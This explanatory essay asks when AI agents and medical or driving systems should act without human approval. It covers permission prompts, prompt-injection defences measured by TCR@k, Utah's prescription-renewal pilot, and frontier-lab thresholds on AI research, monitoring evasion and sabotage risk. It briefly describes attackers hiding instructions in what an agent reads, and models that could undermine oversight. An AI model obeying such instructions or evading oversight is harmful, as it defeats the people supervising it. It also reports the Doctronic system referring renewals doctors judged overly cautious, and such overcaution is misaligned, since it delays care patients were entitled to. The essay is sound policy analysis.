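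Many users avoid the prompts altogether. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits. The 97% does not prove carelessness, since most of the prompts are probably for harmless actions, but people evidently do object when an agent asks about something substantial.

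In a February 2026 study of how people supervise agents, Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action, saying this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It bases this on the shift among experienced users from approving actions to interrupting the agent. The most common reason users interrupt is to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounts for 32% of interruptions. The agent also stops itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

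The study does not show that the new style catches more errors. Watching is also hard to combine with other work. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants said they were still unsure when to check the agent's screen, even though they could take it over.

### Scoring the agent and the person together

If people's attention is limited, a useful agent is one that succeeds without demanding much of it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose a measure of this called TCR@k. It is the task completion rate with at most *k* human interventions per task:

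TCR@k = tasks completed with at most *k* interventions / all tasks

Suppose the refund agent attempts 100 refunds. It completes 60 alone, 25 after one approval and 10 after three approvals, and fails on the other five. TCR@0 is 60%, TCR@1 is 85%, and TCR@3 is 95%, as is TCR@*k* for any larger *k*. The completed refunds required 25 + 30 = 55 interventions in total, which Kolluri and colleagues call the human-in-the-loop load.

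They used these measures to compare defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Their simplest agent needs approval for every consequential action. The others label data as trusted or untrusted, track how it spreads, and ask a person only when the labels can't show that an action complies with the security policy. On a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the simplest agent had a TCR@0 of 24.3% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers' own design, Prudentia, reached 59.1% with the same model, mainly because it plans its work to avoid unnecessary requests.

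Prudentia can also replace many narrow approvals with one broad one. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. The user then has time to read the email carefully, but overlooking a malicious instruction in it exposes all ten jobs to that instruction.

TCR@k measures how much supervision an agent needs, not how good the supervision is. Kolluri and colleagues count interventions in runs without attacks and assume that the person approves the right actions. At *k* = 0, the measure also treats a refund where the agent asked for help the same as one it got wrong without asking. The shop would need to count the wrong refunds separately, because those are the ones that reach customers.

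### A fair comparison

The agent's unattended results should be compared with what the agent and its reviewer achieve in practice. The table applies the earlier formula for a reviewed agent to show the combined success rate when the agent alone succeeds 90% of the time.

| Share of failures the reviewer stops | Success rate with review |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 98% |
| 39%, as with the hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me* | 93.9% |
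| 13.6%, as with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment | 91.4% |

An unattended agent would have to be perfect to match the first reviewer but only slightly better than 90% to match the last. Both experimental rates come from programming, and refunds may be easier to check, so the shop has to measure its own reviewers.

The shop could measure how many failures reviewers stop by randomly assigning refunds to approval or no approval and rechecking them all later, but this is slow when failures are rare. If the agent fails 1% of the time and reviewers stop 14% of the failures, the shop would need about 74,000 refunds in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 200 refunds a day, that would take about two years. Slipping 200 deliberately wrong refunds into the approval queue would be much quicker, and would measure a catch rate near 14% to within about five percentage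 points.

The planted errors might also make reviewers more alert. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak. If the effect is real, reviewers will catch a larger share of errors during the test than they normally do, and the shop would have to keep planting errors to maintain that rate.

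The comparison should also include automated checks, both alone and combined with a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person might contribute far more if they saw only the few requests that an automated check flags as doubtful and had time to examine them, but Anthropic did not test that arrangement.

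A low catch rate on routine prompts is a poor reason to remove people from rare and irreversible decisions. Drawing on practitioners' accounts, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone and ask for extra confirmation when it cannot. The shop might let the agent pay small refunds alone but still require an employee to decide every fraud accusation, however well the agent scores. With two or three accusations a week, the employee would have time to read the order history and hear the customer's side.

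## What has happened where regulators tied autonomy to performance?

In a Utah pilot, an AI system made by Doctronic decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions. Doctors check its work, and the state plans to let them check less of it as evidence accumulates. The pilot is therefore an attempt at something like the success-based condition, in a field where mistakes can injure people.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule if the agency that regulates the field agrees. It grants waivers mainly to learn whether the rule should change. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, and the pilot became public in January 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

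A renewal takes four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system compares the prescription with Surescripts, a database of dispensed medicines.
3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. It sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy, or passes the case to a doctor.

The system handles a narrow class of tasks. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose, and its list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances and injections. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. Most of what counts as success is easy to check, such as whether the right person received the right dose, but it is difficult to check whether the medicine still suits the patient.

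### Three phases and no pass mark

The details are in Schedule B of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed even though it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | What Doctronic starts measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Approval rate, agreement with doctors, successful transmission |
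| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

Press accounts give different numbers. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but the parties changed this so that each medication group now advances after 250 of its own. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors would sample 10% of cases in phase 2, but the agreement allows sampling only in phase 3.

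Counting renewals separately for each group makes the test much stronger. If 5% of renewals are for drugs that prevent blood clots, a pooled count of 250 would include about 12 of them, and 12 successes in a row support a claimed success rate of only 78%. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals before every group has left phase 1.

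The 250 cases provide weaker evidence because they count prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third renewal. One misunderstanding of a patient's medical history could make all of that patient's renewals wrong, so the cases would not be independent.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no required score. The office must approve each move to a new phase and can end the pilot at any time. Officials can therefore decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

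Even a perfect phase 1 would be modest evidence. By the sample-size formula, 250 independent cases without a failure support a success rate of

0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.988

or 98.8% at 95% confidence, so as many as 12 renewals in 1,000 could still be wrong. A perfect record over all 1,250 patients in the first two phases would raise the figure to about 99.8%. Phase 3 would then detect a decline only slowly. If the AI issued 1,000 renewals a month and 1% were wrong, a 10% sample would contain no wrong renewal in 37% of months, and a 5% sample would contain none in about 60%.

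Another co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", as Becker's Hospital Review reported at the launch. Doctronic's evidence to the state was a study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Company staff co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription.

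### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase 1. The last column below applies the published percentages to 100 requests.

| The AI's decision | The first doctor's view | Share of those decisions | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | Renewal was appropriate | 91% | 66 |
| | Wanted more information | 9% | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor (28%) | Passing it on was appropriate | 69% | 19 |
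| | The AI was overly cautious | 31% | 9 |

The first doctor agreed with the AI on about 85 requests in 100. The nine overly cautious decisions each delayed a renewal but left the choice to a doctor, and the state called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The six renewals that a doctor questioned matter more for autonomy, because in phase 2 they would have gone to the pharmacy before anyone reviewed them.

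A second doctor reviewed those six and usually thought the renewal was appropriate. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor accepts it, the AI's score rises from 91% to 97%.

That 97% is a high estimate because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the score but not lower it. If a second doctor had also reviewed the renewals the first had approved and questioned 5% of them, only 86% of the AI's recommendations would have satisfied both doctors.

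Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The success rate that the result can support depends on that number. If doctors had reviewed 100 recommended renewals and accepted 97, the result would support a claimed rate of about 92%. If they had accepted 970 out of 1,000, it would support about 96%.

Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found some of its decisions too cautious. The extra approvals would come from cases the AI had previously declined to approve, where mistakes are probably most common. The 91% and 97% figures are for the system before any such change.

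### Agreement is not the patient's outcome

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review. Hiring outside doctors would remove the conflict of interest, but they would still judge each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, which is a more basic problem.

Suppose a patient takes a blood-pressure medicine, and a recent test at another clinic showed that her kidneys were failing. She doesn't mention it, and the AI recommends a renewal. The doctor reads the AI's notes, sees nothing wrong and agrees. The case is counted as a success in the pilot, even though the AI and the doctor both missed the kidney failure.

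The office acknowledges this risk in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A full medical record may show test results, new diagnoses and drug reactions that a record of dispensed medicines does not. The office concedes that this information is most useful in managing chronic disease, which is what most of these renewals are for. It still recommended against requiring access to the full record. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free appointment, and ask those who decline for a reason. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

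The office also argues that ordinary care often relies on no more information than this. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's records, and busy clinics approve renewals from a queue without examining each patient's latest tests. This is a fair reason not to compare the AI with an ideal doctor, but nobody knows how many ordinary renewals would pass the same review. The agreement doesn't call for a comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way, so it's unclear whether a 97% score is better or worse than current practice.

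Refusing or delaying a renewal can also do harm. The memorandum cites an estimate that failing to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If the AI helped people stay on their medicines, this might outweigh some mistakes. But about three months into the pilot, the office wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of that measurement for later phases.

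The same update contains the pilot's only early evidence about harm. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the medical risk of its disagreements with doctors, and none of the reported cases was worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Doctors were still approving every renewal, so this evidence can't show how many patients would have been harmed without them.

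Following patients for months afterwards would provide better evidence, particularly with a comparison group. It would be quicker to have actors pose as patients with known problems, such as a drug interaction that they mention only if asked. The correct decision would be known in advance, and the test would show whether the AI asks the right questions.

### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

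The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The state also promised the board a larger role in reviewing the data. The reply defends phase 1 well, but it relies on a doctor approving every renewal, and phase 2 removes that safeguard.

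In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, objected more precisely that agreement rates "do not, standing alone, establish" that the system is safe to use independently. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence from varied groups of patients, covering missed problems, medication errors, wrongly refused renewals and any worse results for underserved groups. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until that evidence exists.

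The College is right about agreement rates, and better measurement could answer that objection. But the College also says in its letter that AI should support clinicians' decisions and not replace them, and that objection would apply whatever the evidence showed.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, points out that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in, and that they may find other health problems during the visit. An AI could make every renewal correctly and still cause some patients to miss that care, which no measure of correct renewals would include.

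The criticism had some effect. The board now has a working group that advises the office on new proposals. The office also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, which treats headaches, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Its May memorandum proposed asking patients who take clot-preventing drugs about bleeding before each renewal and sending any worrying answer to a doctor.

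Seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in phase 1. Its first term ended in October 2026, and according to the office's FAQ, officials would have to decide whether to continue the pilot. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the programme. The office had not announced that any medication group had moved to phase 2.

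### A pass mark for acne prescriptions

Utah's newer agreements are closer to the success-based condition. In October 2026 the state approved three more healthcare pilots, including one in which an app from Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes a cream or gel for acne. Unlike Doctronic's system, the app can start a new treatment, but the drugs carry less risk and it can't prescribe pills.

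To advance a phase, Nolla must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). A hard stop is a fact that rules out automatic treatment, such as pregnancy or being under 18. A serious injury to a patient would return every prescription to human review.

Doctronic's system would fail a 95% requirement if only the first doctor's verdict counted (91%) and pass if either doctor's approval were enough (97%). An agreement that sets a pass mark therefore also needs to specify whose opinion counts and what happens when doctors disagree.

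The sample is small for this purpose too. HealthDay reports that the first phase covers 100 patients. If there were one prescription per patient, an AI whose true agreement rate was 93% would have about a 29% chance of scoring 95 or more. The rule on hard stops is a better test in one respect, because whether a patient is pregnant doesn't depend on a doctor's treatment preferences. But most patients won't have a hard stop, so 100 patients may include only a few chances to miss one.

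Utah has also recruited outside organisations to assess new products, though the state still makes the final decision. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the organisations will examine a product's expected benefits, the ways it could fail and the evidence that would change the decision to approve it.

### An eye test with an answer key

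IDx-DR, an earlier medical device, had to pass a much clearer test. It was the first device that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image, and the FDA authorised it in April 2018. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being screened again in 12 months.

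Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and got complete results for 819. Before the trial, they set targets for sensitivity (the share of people with retinopathy whom the device detects) and specificity (the share of people without retinopathy whom the device clears).

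| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The specificity result is convincing because even the bottom of the interval is well above the target. The best estimate for sensitivity also beat its target, but the interval extends below that target, so the true figure could have been about 82%. Only the roughly 200 participants who had the disease provided evidence about how often the device misses it.

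The device's performance could be measured against answers that didn't depend on the device or on a doctor reading its output. Specialist photographers took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded them, so these images could reveal disease the device had missed. Doctronic's reviewers had no equivalent because they worked from the AI's own notes.

A device that misses about one case in eight can still be a reasonable candidate for autonomy, because the disease usually develops slowly, the device recommends another test within a year, and many people with diabetes don't have their eyes examined at all. The same miss rate would be unacceptable for a drug interaction that could kill someone within a week. The targets were suited to one use and are little help in deciding what an AI prescriber should achieve.

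### Counting crashes

Performance is easier to measure in driving than in either medical case. A crash is itself an outcome, so nobody has to predict whether harm will follow. Governments also have decades of records on how often human drivers crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but it gives no crash rate. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the sample-size formula, showing from driving alone that vehicles meet this figure would take about 30 million hours without a death.

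Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out what such requirements mean in miles in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then involved in crashes that killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars were 20% safer than people, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving alone before releasing them, and would need other evidence as well.

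Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so evidence about them accumulates much faster. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared its injury crashes with a human benchmark in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The study covered all of Waymo's driving without a person at the wheel up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

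The benchmark came from police records of human-driven vehicles in the same areas, adjusted for the streets where Waymo operates and for injuries that people don't report to the police. This is much fairer than a comparison with the whole country, where people also drive on icy roads and rural highways. Some uncertainty remains because the adjustments are estimates and Waymo's own employees did the analysis. But federal rules require companies to report such crashes, so outsiders can check the counts.

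The study covers too few miles to show how Waymo compares with human drivers on deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, average human drivers would be involved in crashes that kill only about 0.6 people in 56.7 million miles. The study also compares Waymo with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The British standard is higher because it is based on a careful and competent driver, who crashes less often than the average one.

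Most of this evidence arrived after regulators had allowed the cars to drive alone. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Companies had to provide some evidence at each stage, but not a crash rate precise enough to prove that the cars were safer than people. No regulator could have had that figure without first letting a large fleet onto the roads. The equivalent for Utah would be to allow unattended renewals for the lowest-risk drugs and follow the patients closely.

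California also withdrew permission to run driverless cars without waiting for a crash rate. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report that left out the dragging.

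## How do proposed governance thresholds compare?

California and Utah decided company by company when a machine could work alone. Most other proposals for governing AI set a threshold in advance. Many use capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a developer or government requires extra safeguards or restrictions. A high score therefore leads to more rules, whereas under the success-based condition it allows an agent to act without prior approval.

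The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how developers specify in advance which model abilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without a model's help, and testers measure how much more often they succeed with it. A high score on such a test would not be a reason to give the model more autonomy.

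Both kinds of rule can be reasonable for the same agent. Suppose an AI company has an agent that tries to make the company's next model cheaper to train. The agent edits the training software, runs experiments and submits the changes that seem to help. On a typical assignment it finds a real saving 40% of the time and otherwise submits something useless or harmful. If ten copies work independently on the same assignment,

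pass@10 = 1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.994

pass^10 = 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

The company can test all ten submissions and keep the best, so the agent could speed up the company's research a good deal. That is a reason to protect the model from theft and monitor its actions. But most of the agent's submissions are bad, so it shouldn't add them to the company's software without review.

If its success rate rose to 99.9%, the agent would meet the success-based condition for autonomy, but the case for safeguards would get stronger. The two rules wouldn't contradict each other, because measured success is only a necessary condition for autonomy. The company could still require approval because of what the agent might do to the next model.

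The rules create opposite incentives. A business that wants to stop paying for reviews hopes for a high score, so it has to guard against false passes. A developer near a capability threshold may hope for a low score and has to guard against tests that understate what the model can do. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its safety policy and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a seriously low result was small.

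Missing evidence also has opposite effects. A shop that hasn't tested its refund agent must keep approving refunds itself, whereas a developer that hasn't found that its model crosses a threshold may have no extra obligations. Some developers choose to be more cautious. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

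### Training compute

The simplest thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the first stage of training a large language model, the number is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 17 trillion tokens (fragments of text) takes about 10²⁵ operations, and later stages of training add more. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, and the model's behavior can't distort the estimate.

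| Law | Threshold | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Publish a report before release and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
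| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Meet similar duties, if it is a large developer, and report incidents within 72 hours |

The European threshold creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable. None of the three laws uses its threshold to decide what an agent may do without approval.

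The number of operations used to train a model has also become a poor guide to its capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models were the most capable of their time.

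backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. It is therefore bad news for treaties that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute could miss some highly capable models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anthropic has therefore recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

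Lowering a compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations helps only for a limited time. If better methods halve the operations needed for a given level of capability every six months, a tenfold saving takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 halvings, or about 20 months. After that, a model as capable as one that now needs 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵. An agent that makes training more efficient would shorten that time and so weaken the rule that covers its successors.

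OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested setting limits on pretraining loss, which is closer to a measure of ability than compute is. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. Companies would agree on a series of limits, and each would promise not to cross the next one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a particular milestone. An efficient training method lowers the loss even when it uses little compute, so this measure would catch some of what a compute threshold misses.

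A threshold based on loss would still miss the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a worse loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A limit set between the two losses would have restricted the weaker model but not the stronger one. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that losses are hard to compare across developers because they divide text into tokens differently.

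Kaplan would combine several kinds of evidence: capability scores after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, the pace of AI-assisted research, and findings from outside auditors working inside the company. Together these describe the danger better than any single number, but they are much harder to write into law because people have to judge how to weigh them together.

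### AI that does AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework with thresholds for models that could automate AI research. The worry is that such models could build more capable successors faster than people can check them.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two-part test in Anthropic's July 2026 policy:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
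2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research and not to more compute or other resources.

Anthropic clarified in April that its threshold refers to the pace of progress in capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. Researchers who write code twice as fast won't double that pace if they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

This threshold measures a whole company, so no single agent can pass or fail it. Both an agent that succeeds on 40% of its assignments and one that only makes suggestions could help the company cross it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, reports that METR found most of the gain at the company came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. A test of unattended success would have missed much of that gain.

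*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, which spent more than two months inside Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's test compares with the period before AI contributed much, so the two baselines may differ. Even if they match, METR's range extends well to either side of the threshold.

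Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the test. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

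Crossing the threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it used to. Under the older policy, a model that crossed a threshold for AI research required an "affirmative case", a written argument that identified the main risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. The company had also pledged to stop training if it could not be certain that a sufficiently capable model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced this pledge with more flexible responses in February 2026, partly because competitors might go ahead anyway.

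Anthropic now publishes goals for its safety work and regular reports on the risks from its models. The misalignment case in its August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic's policy allows it to pause development but doesn't require it to. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

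The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a higher security standard. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, which could be shown by an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or by several months in which each new generation of model takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. At that level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. The framework treats the ability to work alone for long periods as a research topic and sets no threshold for it.

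Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also has two levels for AI research. The first covers a model whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the second covers one that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. Crossing either level calls for stronger security and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind extends this review to large-scale internal use, because an agent that does AI research may never be released to customers. A further, exploratory level covers models that might be able to work around basic oversight and undermine human control.

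OpenAI's halt is therefore the firmest written consequence, but it applies only at a level that a company could reach after years of AI doing much of its research. All three companies also decide for themselves whether their own models have crossed the threshold. That is a bigger weakness here than for the refund agent, because a shop bears the losses from many of its own mistakes, while much of the harm from an AI company's mistake could fall on everyone else.

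Anthropic has added a rule that doesn't depend on the threshold. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, even if the agent doing the research has never made an error. Safety and security research is exempt.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between the two kinds of research, and that the announcement doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to that of its own risk teams. They could check both the line and the 14 days if Anthropic gave them that job and let them publish their findings.

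Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would make parts of this compulsory. According to Tech Trenches, a government agency would set capability thresholds and could block a model that crossed one without matching safeguards. Frontier developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. The proposal has no bill text yet.

### Certificates for autonomy

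Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, from one where the user operates the agent to one where the user only observes it. They propose certifying the agent's design. Each certificate would state the highest level at which a particular agent may operate in a particular environment. A government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company could issue the certificate if it is independent of the developer.

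To get an autonomy certificate, the developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the chosen level and no higher. The issuer then runs private tests. For the refund agent at level 4, these might check that it always stops for a signature on refunds above $100, even when a customer insists the matter is urgent.

The certificate doesn't establish that the agent handles refunds well. An agent could stop at exactly the right moments and still send $65 for the $40 kettle. The proposal comes closer to measuring this in its "assisted evaluation", which works as follows:

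1. The agent attempts the tasks with nobody to help it. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold *T*, the evaluator classes it as level 5.
2. If not, a person becomes available to approve or reject its actions, and the agent tries again.
3. The person does a little more in each round until the agent reaches *T*. The help it needed determines its level.

Suppose *T* is 99%. The refund agent gets 96% right alone and 99.3% when an employee can approve or reject its payments, so it is rated level 4. A highly capable agent that always waits for a signature would also fail the first round, because nobody would be there to sign. The rating therefore depends on how developers designed the agent as well as how capable it is.

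Feng and colleagues do not specify a value for *T*. Their procedure also identifies how much help an agent needs to succeed, which is different from how much supervision it should have. An agent that passes without help could still be a bad candidate for level 5 if its rare failures are catastrophic.

Some capability thresholds depend on whether a model can complete a dangerous task by itself, such as earning its own revenue. A good criticism of these thresholds is that a pass-or-fail test rates an agent that can do the task alone as much more dangerous than one that needs a single click of approval. Yet anyone willing to click gets the same result from the second agent. For example, a research agent whose plan an employee approves each morning without much thought could accelerate research almost as much as an agent that never asks for approval.

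### Singapore's framework and the EU's duties

Other rules sort uses of AI by risk and attach duties to the riskier ones. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework for agents, from May 2026, comes closest of these to the success-based condition because it calls for testing the whole task before release. It also recommends testing how an agent handles errors, running all tests repeatedly under realistic conditions, and releasing the agent gradually.

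IMDA sets no pass mark for these tests. Each organisation assesses how likely an error is and how much harm it could do, reduces the risk, and decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The framework is voluntary and carries no penalties of its own, and most of its advice begins with "organisations should consider".

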